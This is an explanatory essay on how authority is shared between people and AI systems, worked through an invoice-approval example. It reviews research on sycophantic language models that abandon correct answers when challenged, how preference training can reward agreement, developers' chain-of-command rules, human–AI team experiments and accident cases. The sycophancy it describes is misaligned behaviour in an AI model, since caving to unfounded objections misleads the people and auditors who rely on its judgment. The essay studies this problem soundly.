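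These were mostly small models that had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when models could not finish their reasoning, caving in and correcting mistakes looked like one general tendency to change answers. When they had room to reason, the two became distinct, and self-correction was the larger effect. *Not One Belief* (2026), which studied short factual answers, found instead that empty challenges led models to abandon correct answers but not to fix wrong ones. A company that lets its invoice system answer an objection only with "pay" or "hold" may be partly causing the system to cave in.

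Whether a challenge helps also depends on how accurate the system was to begin with. If it is right with probability *a*, abandons right answers at rate *c* and repairs wrong ones at rate *r*, a challenge to every answer improves accuracy only if

(1 − *a*)·*r* > *a*·*c*

If a system is 90 per cent accurate and its answers are challenged at random, deferring improves its accuracy only if *r*, the share of challenged wrong answers it corrects, is more than nine times *c*, the share of challenged correct answers it abandons. Reviewers don't object at random, though. If half of the answers the manager challenges are wrong, *r* only has to exceed *c*.

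Recent commercial models are still sycophantic in longer conversations. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models, including Grok 4.6 and Kimi K3, on 390 conversations designed to draw out sycophancy. Of the failures it identified, 94 per cent came after the first reply, so a test with a single exchange would miss most of them. Instructing the models to be factual reduced sycophancy in all eight but made them colder in conversations that called for some validation. The colder tone may matter little in accounts work such as processing invoices, which doesn't call for emotional support.

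### How training on approval can reward agreement

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces what they call a base model. They then train it on example conversations. In a further stage, people compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what people chose. In one common method, a separate reward model learns to give each answer a score *s*, so that

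probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1/(1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B))

Suppose a user insists on a wrong answer, and one reply politely agrees while another politely corrects the user. If people choose the agreeable reply 55 per cent of the time, the reward model learns to score it ln(55/45), or about 0.2, higher. Training with that reward model then pushes the AI system towards agreeing, although nobody asked for that. People may choose the agreeable reply because they don't know the right answer themselves, and a confident reply that confirms what they already think will look more accurate.

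*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites earlier work by Sharma and colleagues that traced sycophancy partly to this kind of bias in human preference data. Results from Yao's group complicate that explanation. Base models mostly kept their answers when challenged, so later training does seem to teach models to back down. But the habit was already present after training on example conversations, before any preference-based stage. The preference stage reduced it in the Tülu 3 family of models, while in the OLMo 2 family it grew at every stage. Example conversations in which an assistant graciously accepts a correction might be enough to teach the habit, although Yao's group did not isolate which examples were responsible.

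Sensitivity to the source of a claim, by contrast, seems to begin in pretraining. Every base model that Yao and colleagues tested already gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Later training often enlarged the difference but rarely reversed it. This is consistent with the role-play experiment, in which preference training did not significantly change how much rank affected persuasion or compliance. Correcting the bias in human ratings might therefore make a model less likely to back down under an objection without changing how much weight it gives to titles.

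### Why a compliant system is a poor check

A company may have a manager decide first and then use an AI system to check her decision against the file for errors. Suppose she wrongly approves ten invoices and the system flags eight. She accepts four of the flags and disputes the other four. If the system withdraws three of the disputed flags, the company catches five errors instead of eight. Nobody else is likely to catch the other three, because she was sure enough of those approvals to argue for them.

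If a system gives way almost as often when a reviewer is wrong as when she is right, its agreement is poor evidence that she is right. Suppose the system recommends "hold", and a manager has read its reasons but is still 60 per cent sure that the invoice is genuine. She objects, and the system changes to "pay". If it changes 90 per cent of the time when she is right and 80 per cent when she is wrong, the change should raise her confidence only to 63 per cent. If the second figure were 20 per cent, she could be 87 per cent sure.

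The payment record would show the manager and the system in agreement in both cases. An auditor would see two approvals even when the system had only repeated the manager's judgment. A company can prevent this by storing the system's original recommendation and the objection that changed it.

A system that never gave way would be just as poor a partner, because the manager sometimes knows things that aren't in the file. The system should respond differently to "Are you sure?" than to "The supplier called yesterday and admitted billing us twice," because the second message contains a verifiable fact that bears on the payment. Yao and colleagues describe roughly this standard. A good model would keep an answer it was confident in when someone objected without giving a reason, give credible sources more weight than discredited ones, and yield more readily when it was unsure, but none of their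 13 models did all three.

An AI system that holds to its answer also needs to make that clear to the manager. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that models often mix corrections with affirmation and hedging, and that the phrasing of a correction is related to how well it changes people's beliefs. A manager can miss an objection worded this way, just as a captain can miss a first officer's hint.

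The problem can spread if the company adds more agents. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), an agent deciding for a group became less accurate as more agents opposed it, as those agents became more capable, and as their arguments grew longer. If three agents check a decision but defer to one another, they may protect the company no better than a single agent would.

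### What developers ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules on whose instructions their models should follow. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec sets out a chain of command. OpenAI's fundamental rules come first, and nobody can override them. Next come its system-level rules, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product on the model, then those of the user, and finally default guidelines that any of them can change. Text in attached files and the output of software tools carry no authority by default. For example, the model should treat the sentence "approve this payment immediately" in an invoice as information about the invoice, not as an order.

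Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should generally trust Anthropic most, then "operators", the businesses that deploy Claude, and then users. This ranking is not strict. Operators can restrict what Claude does for users but cannot turn it against users' basic interests, and Claude may refuse a clearly unethical request even from Anthropic. Whether a party counts as an operator or a user depends on its role in the conversation, not on whether it is a person or another AI.

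The constitution also says that if an agent with no power to approve something relays an approval, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved it. Claude should be sceptical of appeals to urgency or special authority. If Claude followed these rules, it would not release a payment just because an agent called itself "Chief Financial Officer".

Under both documents, the model should raise objections as well as follow instructions. The Model Spec tells the model not to be sycophantic and to keep the facts in its answer the same however the user phrases the question. The model may push back when a request seems to conflict with the user's interests, but should respect the user's final decision. Anthropic wants Claude to say when a course of action looks mistaken but leave the decision to the person entitled to make it. Claude can decline to take part in something it judges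 wrong, as a conscientious objector would, but it should not deceive people or sabotage their efforts to correct it.

These rules distinguish carrying out an instruction from accepting a claim. The models in the experiments often failed to make this distinction. If the manager has the right to release a payment and tells the invoice system to go ahead, the system can prepare the payment and still report that the bank details don't match last year's. Her authority over the payment is no reason for the system to change its assessment of the bank details.

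## How do mixed teams settle who leads, and do they decide better for it?

A reviewer who defers too readily and a system that gives way too easily can still decide well together if each catches the other's mistakes. To find out whether a team decides well, researchers have to compare its results with each member's results alone. On average, people have done better with an AI system than without one, but the team has done worse than its better member alone.

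Suppose the invoice manager alone would decide 80 of the day's hundred invoices correctly, the system alone would decide 90, and the two together would decide 86. The manager does better with the system's help, but the company would get more invoices right by using the system alone. Researchers call it augmentation when the team outperforms the person alone, and synergy only when it outperforms both the person and the system.

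### Does the team beat its better member?

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that allowed both comparisons. They put the results on a common scale, Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

*g* = (team's average score − comparison's average score) / standard deviation of the scores

If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points. The teams beat people working alone by a *g* of 0.64, but fell 0.23 short of the better member, human or AI, working alone.

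Teams gained 0.46 when the person was better than the AI and lost 0.54 when the AI was better, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). One likely reason is that the person usually decides. A person who is better than the AI can ignore its bad suggestions and use a few good ones, while a weaker person lowers the team's score whenever she overrules the AI without good grounds. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also reports that teams showed losses in decision tasks and gains in creating content, and that the studies from 2022–23 alone showed no overall effect.

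That last result left open the possibility that newer systems would close the gap. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely new studies. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, teams outperformed people alone by 0.53. Only 171 comparisons also tested the AI alone, and in those, teams did worse by 0.35 than the better of the person and the AI working alone (95 per cent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

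AI agents found, read and coded the papers for this update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Results differed so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace. The comparison is also slightly unfair to teams, because when two members are equally good, one will score higher by luck and the team has to beat that score. This can't explain much of the shortfall where one member is clearly stronger.

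Teams may do better when people can find out who was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 studies behind the 2024 figures and found tentative evidence of higher synergy when participants learned the outcomes of their decisions. AI explanations were associated with positive synergy when participants also got this feedback, and with negative synergy when they didn't. An invoice manager who hears about a forgery weeks later, if at all, is working without that feedback.

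### Pooling what each member knows

A person and an AI system should gain most from working together when each has facts the other lacks. Psychologists study this situation with the hidden-profile task, in which the experimenter gives some facts to every team member and each of the others to only one. The shared facts point to the wrong answer, so the team can identify the right one only by pooling what each member alone knows.

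In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) ran such a task with 215 students in 81 teams. Each team had to choose an airline pilot from four candidates, the best of whom had the most strengths and the fewest weaknesses. The researchers divided the facts as follows.

| Candidate | What each member saw | What the whole team knew |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma (the best) | 3 strengths, 3 weaknesses | 7 strengths, 3 weaknesses |
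| Each of the other three | 4 strengths, 2 weaknesses | 4 strengths, 6 weaknesses |

Team members memorised their own facts and then had up to 30 minutes to talk. Some teams had a chatbot called Alex, which ran on GPT-3.5. In one condition Alex had all the facts. In another it replaced a human member and had only that person's facts. The teams did not know how much information Alex had, and in both conditions it could only advise them.

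| Team | Chose Gamma | Facts held by one member that came up in discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | 28% | 39% |
| Three people and a fully informed AI | 68% | 79% |
| Two people and a partly informed AI | 29% | 58% |

Guessing would have been right 25 per cent of the time. Human teams tend to fail at this task because they bargain over their initial preferences and spend more of the discussion on facts that everyone already has. Six of the seven human teams that chose Gamma included someone who had favoured it from the start. The fully informed AI made success independent of members' initial preferences and led teams to discuss shared and unshared facts about equally.

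The partly informed version of the AI, Alex, had information that nobody else could confirm. Teams questioned its answers more than those of the fully informed version, trusted it less and followed its recommendation 41 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent. They were right to reject the recommendation, because the researchers had set up this version to favour a wrong candidate. But its facts were accurate, and the teams needed them. All eight teams that succeeded in this condition already had a member who preferred Gamma, so Alex's facts may not have persuaded anyone.

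The experiment is better evidence about information than about teamwork, because an AI that holds every fact doesn't have to piece the answer together. Zercher's group built the fully informed Alex to recommend Gamma, so Alex alone would presumably have been right every time, yet the teams that had it were still wrong in almost a third of cases. The experiment also used GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model, and its third condition had two people talking instead of three.

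Real offices are more like that third condition. The system has the supplier's bank details, the manager has heard from the supplier by phone, and a warehouse clerk knows that half the goods arrived broken. The manager could reasonably reject the system's recommendation to pay and still want to know that the bank account is new. She can more easily reject the recommendation and still use the facts if the screen lists the two separately.

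### From doing the work to directing it

When an AI agent can both give advice and do the work, people start to behave more like managers. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) had 2,234 people spend 40 minutes producing advertisements for a think tank. Each worked with either another person or an agent running GPT-4o. They were not told which until afterwards, but nearly 95 per cent of those with an agent guessed correctly. The agent could chat, write and edit text, and choose or generate images, but only the person could submit a finished ad.

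People with an agent sent 62 per cent more messages than people with a human partner. A larger share of their messages concerned the task, and a smaller share were social or emotional. They made 62 per cent fewer direct edits to the text and left 58 per cent of the text work to the agent. In human pairs, each person necessarily leaves 50 per cent to their partner on average. Ju and Aral attributed large blocks of text that appeared at once to the agent, so they may have credited it with some text that people pasted in.

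The right to submit was the only part of these roles that anyone assigned. Instructions and plans were associated with better ads when the partner was an agent, but with worse text and images when the partner was a person. This is only a correlation, but a plausible reason is that human partners want some say in the headline.

Teams of one person and one AI agent wrote better text than human pairs, but they chose worse images and their ads were more alike. When Ju and Aral ran a sample of about 2,000 ads on the social network X, ads from the two kinds of team performed about equally well. In the paper's headline result, people with an agent submitted 50 per cent more ads per worker. But a human pair has two workers, so it still produced about four ads for every three from a person and an agent. Nobody in the experiment worked alone, so it can't show how much of the output the agent added,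 or how much time people lost by negotiating with each other.

### Handing over a question or checking the answer

A person can let an AI system act without seeing what it will do, or wait for its answer and decide whether to use it. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied both decisions in 24 quiz matches with 23 experienced players. Each team had up to three players and two AI agents. Before each game, the teams picked their agents from a pool of 16, knowing them only by nicknames.

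Some questions went to whoever pressed a buzzer first. A team that answered wrongly could lose five points and be shut out of the question. An agent could buzz in and answer without human approval unless the people had muted it beforehand. One agent buzzed early, with 90 per cent confidence that the answer was Willy Wonka. The correct answer was Christ, and the agent's team immediately asked to mute it.

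Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their agents on. Overall, they captured 79 per cent of the points that perfect muting would have gained. But they muted too late in 73 per cent of cases, often after the agent had already lost them points. In another 18 per cent they muted too early, by almost ten questions on average. The ninth team, a strong one, muted so much that it lost points its agents would have won.

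On the other questions, the people agreed on a first answer, saw the two agents' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave the team's final answer.

| Answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| The people's first answer | 42.6% |
| One of the two agents, picked at random | 59.2% |
| The better agent on each question, picked with hindsight | 77.5% |
| The team's final answer | 81.4% |

This is real synergy, since the teams did better than even a perfect choice between their agents would have done. They sometimes reached a correct answer when neither the people nor the agents had been right at first. They replaced a correct answer with a wrong one from the AI 1.5 per cent of the time, and missed 3.7 per cent of their chances to correct a wrong answer. Both error rates are far lower than those of radiologists and teachers who reviewed AI output on their own.

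Several features of the quiz favoured the teams. Gor and colleagues used questions written so that people and AI would fail in different places, and the players soon saw which agents were getting answers right. Over the rounds, they became much better at choosing between two agents that disagreed. The people's first answers didn't count towards the score, so they may not have tried their hardest on them. The 16 agents also ranged in accuracy from 30 to 80 per cent. If that range refers to the same questions, the best agent alone would have done almost as well as the average team.

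A muted agent could not buzz, but the team still saw its answers to the other questions, so members could keep using it as an adviser after they stopped trusting it to act. An invoice office could do the same after a week of errors by no longer letting the system pay small bills automatically but keeping its recommendations on screen.

### When the AI decides who acts

In the quiz, people decided when the AI could act. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reversed this in a maze game with many steps. A language model and a person each controlled a figure, and the team won when either figure reached the exit. Only one figure could move per turn, and the model chose which. It could move its own figure, ask the person to move in a particular direction, or let the person choose the direction. The person could ignore a suggested direction but could move only when the model offered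 them the turn.

The researchers first tested how well four models solved the maze alone. They then varied who started closer to the exit and recorded how often the model gave the person the first move.

| Model | Mazes solved alone | Model closer | Equally close | Person closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 100% | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
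| Command R | 22% | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

The three capable models involved the person mostly when the person was better placed, while Command R involved the person almost regardless of position. Averaged over the three starting positions, Command R gave away 42.5 per cent of first moves and GPT 5.6 Sol only 27.5 per cent. A company that judged these systems by how often they consulted people would therefore prefer Command R, the worse of the two. It would be similarly misleading to judge the invoice system by how often it refers cases to the manager, unless someone also checked whether it was likely to get those cases wrong.

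No model ever left the first move entirely to the person, which was reasonable because the model saw the whole maze and the person saw only the area around their own figure. The person's advantage was position rather than knowledge, so the game did not test whether a model will hand over to someone who knows something it doesn't. The only human players were four of the paper's authors, who knew what the study was about. Given these limits, Li and colleagues describe the results as an association within four models and one game.

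### Fixed roles or a lead that moves

Suppose 80 of the day's invoices come from regular suppliers and 20 from new ones. The system decides correctly on 95 per cent of the regular ones but only 60 per cent of the new ones, and the manager would get 80 per cent of either kind right if she had the time. The company gets 76 + 12 = 88 right if the system decides on all of them, 80 if the manager does, and 76 + 16 = 92 if the system decides on the regular suppliers and the manager on the new ones.

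The gain depends on sending each invoice to the right party. If a quarter of each kind went to the wrong one, the total would be 57 + 16 for the regular suppliers and 12 + 3 for the new ones. That is 88 again, so the company would have gained nothing by dividing the work.

The research is consistent with this picture, though no study here randomly assigned teams to fixed or shifting leadership. Vaccaro and colleagues found more synergy where people and AI handled different parts of a task. They call that analysis exploratory because experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways. The quiz teams let agents answer questions on literature and military history and muted them more on music and spatial reasoning, where the agents did worse. Greer's group found that hierarchy did more harm in human teams whose members had different skills, which is also evidence against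 giving one member the lead on every question.

Letting the lead change between team members is harder than keeping it fixed because somebody has to know who is better at what, and the quiz teams often found out too late. Frequent changes could also leave people unsure who was responsible for a check. A sensible compromise for the invoice office would be to assign the lead for each type of invoice, publish the assignments, and revise them every few months using a record of who had been right.

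### An AI whose job is to object

Crew resource management tries to teach junior people to speak up. A company could instead assign an AI system to raise objections, since it has no career to protect. Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, provide some evidence on what would happen. They put 905 participants into groups of three for a ten-minute online chat. Some groups were all human, and the others included one or two AI members posing as people. Each AI was either supportive, which meant encouraging others and building agreement, or contrarian, which meant questioning assumptions and challenging any emerging consensus.

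Participants identified an AI member as AI only 31 per cent of the time. Groups of two people and a contrarian AI scored 0.67 standard deviations lower than all-human groups on psychological safety, the sense that it is safe to speak up and take risks in a team. Independent raters also scored the quality of their discussions 0.86 standard deviations lower. A supportive AI raised discussion quality by 0.59 standard deviations and left psychological safety about the same. Adding an AI to ensure dissent could therefore make the people in a group less willing to disagree.

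The contrarian AI may still have helped people think. Participants did their task alone before and after the chat, and one task was to rank salvaged items by their usefulness for surviving a crash in freezing wilderness. People who had chatted with one contrarian AI improved on this task by 0.85 standard deviations more than people in all-human groups, and those who had chatted with two supportive AIs improved by 0.62 more. These gains may instead have come from the AIs passing on some of the experts' ranking, which could have been in their training data because the exercise dates from the 1980s. The other two tasks, an ethical dilemma and a film plot, showed no clear benefit.

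Yan and colleagues' contrarian AI also used more negative and moralising language than the human members, so the experiment can't separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of tone. Participants mostly failed to recognise it as AI, so they probably thought they were dealing with a difficult person. Staff who knew that a system had been instructed to object might take less offence, but they might also take less notice of its objections.

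Managers would have good reason to take less notice of a system that always objects. Suppose one invoice in 50 is forged. If the system objects to every payment, the chance of forgery after an objection is still 2 per cent. If it objects to 80 per cent of forged invoices and 5 per cent of genuine ones, an objection raises the chance to about 25 per cent. A system that always objects is useful only if its arguments contain facts the manager hasn't considered, and a manager who handles a hundred payments a day would have to read a hundred arguments to find them.

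In the quiz matches, when one of the two agents backed the people's wrong first answer, teams failed to switch to a correct alternative about 60 per cent of the time (the paper gives both 57.6 and 60.7). This suggests that reviewers easily dismiss a dissenting opinion when another supports their own, so a company that adds a second AI system to challenge the first should expect the manager to often side with whichever one confirms her view.

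### Who had authority in these experiments

In many of these studies, people and AI worked on the same team, and neither was the other's superior. Each side's rights varied from study to study.

| Study | Rights of the people | Rights of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Zercher and colleagues | Chose the candidate together, as equals | Could only advise |
| Ju and Aral | Could edit everything and submit the ad | Could edit everything but not submit |
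| Gor and colleagues | Gave the final answer in discussion and could mute an agent | Could answer buzzer questions unless muted |
| Li and colleagues | Chose the direction of their own moves | Decided who moved on every turn |
| Yan and colleagues | Each gave their own final answer | Took part as an apparent equal |

People had formal authority over the AI in the pilot-selection, advertising and quiz experiments, although in the quiz an agent they hadn't muted could commit the team to an answer. The AI had authority over the person only in the maze experiment, where it controlled just whose turn it was. In the survival, ethics and film-plot groups, no member had authority over another.

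None of the five experiments varied only these rights, so they can't show whether a team would have done better if authority had been assigned differently. For example, Zercher and colleagues' teams might have chosen Gamma more often if a fully informed Alex had made the decision, and less often if a partly informed one had. The people in these teams also had no assigned rank over one another. In a company, the manager may weigh the system's facts while her director waits for an answer, and a warehouse clerk who knows about the broken goods may be reluctant to contradict either of them.

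## Who should have the final say when the two disagree?

None of the team experiments varied only who had the final say. The case for giving it to the person or to the system therefore rests mostly on arithmetic, accident investigations and theory.

### When a right to overrule raises accuracy

Suppose the invoice system is right about a share *a* of invoices. The manager overrules it on a share *q* of those it gets wrong and a share *f* of those it gets right. The only answers are "pay" and "hold", so overruling a wrong answer always produces the right one. Together they reach

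joint accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*q*

The system alone would reach *a*. Her right to overrule therefore adds (1 − *a*)*q* and costs *af*. By the same reasoning as for challenges to a system's answers, it raises accuracy only if

*q*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

For a system that is right 95 per cent of the time, the ratio of *q* to *f* must exceed 19 for the manager's changes to improve accuracy. If she catches 40 per cent of its errors (*q* = 0.40) and wrongly reverses 3 per cent of its correct answers (*f* = 0.03), the ratio is about 13 and accuracy falls to 94.15 per cent. If she wrongly reverses only 1 per cent, the ratio is 40 and accuracy rises to 96.05 per cent. In a thousand invoices, she corrects an average of 20 errors in both cases, but introduces 28.5 at the higher reversal rate and 9.5 at the lower one.

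The condition means that she must be right on more than half of the invoices where she overrules the system. A company can check this without knowing *a*, *q* or *f* by sampling those invoices and finding out who was correct.

The required ratio rises quickly as systems become more accurate. It is 4 for a system that is right 80 per cent of the time, 9 at 90 per cent and 99 at 99 per cent. A manager who improved on the decisions of last year's software could therefore make the decisions of this year's more accurate version worse, even if she works in the same way. The most experienced radiologists in the mammogram study had a ratio of about 2.6, so they would improve on a system only if it was right less than about 72 per cent of the time.

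A manager may still have good reason to overrule an accurate system. She may be right nine times in ten when a supplier has told her something that isn't in the file, but usually wrong when an invoice just seems odd to her. A company could continue to let her overrule the system when she has information it lacks, and ask for a second opinion when she only has a suspicion.

### When one error costs more than the other

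Accuracy counts every mistake equally. Let *L*_w be the loss from letting a wrong recommendation stand and *L*_r the loss from reversing a right one. The right to overrule then saves money only if

*q*/*f* > *a*·*L*_r / ((1 − *a*)·*L*_w)

Suppose again that paying a forged invoice does twenty times the damage of holding a genuine one, and that the system is right in about 95 per cent of both its "pay" and its "hold" recommendations. When it recommends "pay", the required ratio falls from 19 to 0.95. Even the manager who reversed 3 per cent of correct answers now saves the company money, although she makes its decisions less accurate. In a thousand such recommendations, she wrongly holds 28 or 29 genuine invoices but stops 20 forgeries, which would have done as much damage as wrongly holding 400 invoices.

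When the system recommends "hold", the required ratio rises to 380. To meet it, a manager who released 40 per cent of the genuine invoices the system stopped could release at most about one in a thousand of the forged ones.

The same manager should therefore be free to stop any payment on her own but not to release one that the system has stopped. Whether the human or the AI should have the final say depends on which of them wants to stop the payment.

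### When there is no time to ask

Many engineers follow a principle called human-centred automation, which says that the human must have final authority over the machine. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that whether this is correct depends on the situation. Their first example is a driver who has not braked although the car in front is slowing sharply. A computer that detects this can sound a warning or apply the brakes itself. Its chances of preventing an accident are

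by warning: *d*·*n*·*r*

by braking: *d*·*n*

Here *d* is the probability that the computer recognises the danger, *n* is the probability that it detects that the driver isn't braking, and *r* is the probability that the driver responds to the warning in time. Since *r* cannot exceed 1, automatic braking prevents at least as many accidents as a warning does. With *d* = 0.95, *n* = 0.99 and *r* = 0.7, braking would prevent 94 per cent of accidents and a warning 66 per cent.

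The computer can also detect danger where there is none. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that false alarms are equally likely under both designs but do more harm when the car brakes by itself, because another car may run into it from behind. They show that a machine with authority to act prevents more accidents, but they do not weigh this benefit against the harm from false alarms, so their argument is not quite enough to show that the machine should have that authority. Suppose that drivers are not braking in 100,000 episodes, of which 100 are dangerous, and that the computer wrongly detects danger in 1 per cent of the safe ones. Automatic braking would then prevent about 28 more accidents than a warning would, but it would also cause about 990 needless stops. It is the better design only if preventing one accident justifies replacing about 35 needless warnings with needless stops.

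Timing strengthens the case for automatic brakes. A computer can reduce false alarms by waiting for more information before it judges the situation. Waiting makes a warning less useful because the driver has less time to respond, but automatic brakes don't depend on a person reacting.

In the second example, the driver is about to change lanes into the path of a faster car. The computer can warn the driver, stiffen the steering wheel so that changing lanes takes more force (soft protection), or ignore the driver's steering for a moment (hard protection). Hard protection prevents the most accidents because it works even if the driver persists. But if the computer is wrong, hard protection blocks a safe lane change that the driver could have completed under soft protection. Mistakes are more likely here than with braking because the computer has to infer what the driver intends from signs such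 as frequent glances at the side mirror.

Inagaki and two colleagues tested both situations in a driving simulator. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection. The simulated computer never made a mistake, so errors can't explain their reluctance. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do but resist one that prevents them from doing what they want. They propose letting the machine step in and the person take authority back, as soft protection does. Muslim and Itoh (2018), in *A theoretical framework for designing human-centered automotive automation systems*, also report that hard protection was safer in earlier research but drivers preferred soft protection. They add that an automatic action can surprise a driver who intended something else, and that the surprise may cause distrust.

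Regulators have also objected that drivers may stop paying attention if they expect the car to save them. According to Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, this concern was behind a decision in Japan to have emergency braking reduce the damage of a collision rather than prevent it. Inagaki doubts that drivers would rely on such a system, because they seldom see it work, gain no useful free time from the few seconds in which it acts, and would be risking their lives. This argument is plausible for the emergency itself but weaker for the driving that precedes it, when a driver might follow more closely or look at a phone because the brakes are there as a backup. Inagaki offers no measurements to settle the question.

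An invoice office rarely faces an emergency that requires a response within seconds, but some bank transfers are hard to reverse once sent. One form of soft protection is a system that holds a suspicious transfer shortly before the bank's deadline and lets the manager release it after an extra check.

### Two opposite orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots were on crossing paths at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both. He was also guiding a late flight to another airport from a second workstation, and technicians had taken his main telephone system and a visual conflict alert out of service.

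Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that follows fixed rules and coordinates with the equipment on the other aircraft. It tells one crew to climb and the other to descend, and the pilots have to carry out the command. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation agency BFU, gives the following sequence of events.

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
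|---|---|
| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot says that TCAS is telling them to climb, and the pilot in command replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats his order to descend |
| 13 | The Boeing crew report their TCAS descent by radio, but the controller does not notice the message |
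| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb faster, and the copilot points this out again |

Both aircraft kept descending until they collided, killing all 71 people on board.

The copilot sat behind the other pilots and had no official function on that flight. Like the junior officers at Portland and Tenerife, he spoke up with the crucial information, but it did not change the decision. The pilot in command had to choose between a machine and a human controller who seemed to understand the situation and had just repeated his order. But the controller did not know what TCAS had commanded, because the system sent nothing to the ground. He also told the crew to look for the other aircraft on their right when it was on their left.

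The BFU concluded that the controller's order, although late, would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. If both crews had followed TCAS, one would have climbed and the other descended. The aircraft would probably have missed each other if both crews had obeyed the same authority, but they collided because the Tupolev crew followed the controller while the Boeing crew followed TCAS. The accuracy condition does not account for this danger because it treats each decision separately, whereas the right choice for the Tupolev crew depended on what the Boeing crew were doing.

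The rules at the time were unclear about which order pilots should follow. The Tupolev operator's manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions but also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS command. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control. Procedures from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, left pilots full authority to use their best judgment. The BFU accepted that the pilot should have the final say, but observed that a pilot in this situation has no better basis for deciding than TCAS itself.

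ICAO had already told pilots to follow TCAS when a controller's instruction conflicted with it. The guidance was in a less prominent document, its training objectives of 1997, and ICAO (2002) reminded governments of it in a letter sent two months after the crash. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) describes an earlier warning, a near-collision over Japan in January 2001 that injured passengers and crew. There too, a controller's instruction had conflicted with the collision-avoidance system, and a crew had manoeuvred against the system's command.

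ICAO then wrote this precedence into its main operating procedures, which took effect in 2003. Under the amended wording, pilots must follow a TCAS command at once, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or the ground take precedence over TCAS. Once a pilot reports a TCAS manoeuvre, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports returning to the earlier clearance. In the US, the FAA's *Responding to a TCAS resolution advisory (RA)* repeats the rule and tells pilots to follow the command despite what they see outside the window.

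ICAO has two narrow reasons for having pilots follow TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, when it conflicts with a controller's instruction. The controller may not know about the TCAS command, and the commands to the two aircraft complement each other only if both crews obey. Neither reason depends on software judging traffic better than controllers do, and controllers still keep aircraft apart until the last moments of a conflict.

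A manager with all afternoon to examine a payment is in a different position, so the rule is weak evidence that an invoice system's decision should override hers. It is better evidence for deciding in advance whose instruction takes precedence. If the system has sent the bank an order to stop a transfer while a director tells a clerk to send it, the clerk needs to know beforehand which instruction to follow, and the director needs to see that the system has intervened.

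### Authority changes how hard people look

The accuracy condition treats the manager's catch rate as fixed, but that rate depends on how many files she reads, which may depend on who decides. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) build on Aghion and Tirole's model to examine this in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. In the paper's model, an employer gives the right to decide either to a person or to an AI system. The AI's choices match the employer's interests more closely, but the person can learn more about the options by making an effort.

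Suppose the invoice system makes a clear recommendation on ninety invoices out of a hundred. If those recommendations are final, anything the manager learns can affect only the other ten. She has more reason to open the files if she has the final say on all hundred, because what she learns can then affect any of them.

Athey, Bryan and Gans find that an employer who needs a person's effort is more likely to give her the final say, even though the AI would choose more in the employer's interest. They also find that such an employer may invest less in the AI's reliability or adopt a biased system, because a person who can't rely on the AI has more reason to examine the case herself.

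In the invoice office, making the system less reliable to keep the manager alert would help only if she became much better at catching errors. When the system is right 95 per cent of the time, a manager who catches 40 per cent of its errors and wrongly reverses 1 per cent of its correct answers raises the company's accuracy to 96.05 per cent. If the system were right only 90 per cent of the time and her rate of wrong reversals stayed the same, she would have to catch almost 70 per cent of its errors to reach the same result.

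The theory also assumes that the person cares which option wins. A manager who mostly wants to clear her queue gains little from reading a file, even if she has the final say, and one with more files than she can read can't respond to the incentive. The model identifies a real drawback of giving the system the final say, but it does not measure how large that drawback is for a given company.

### Why a machine might wait to be stopped

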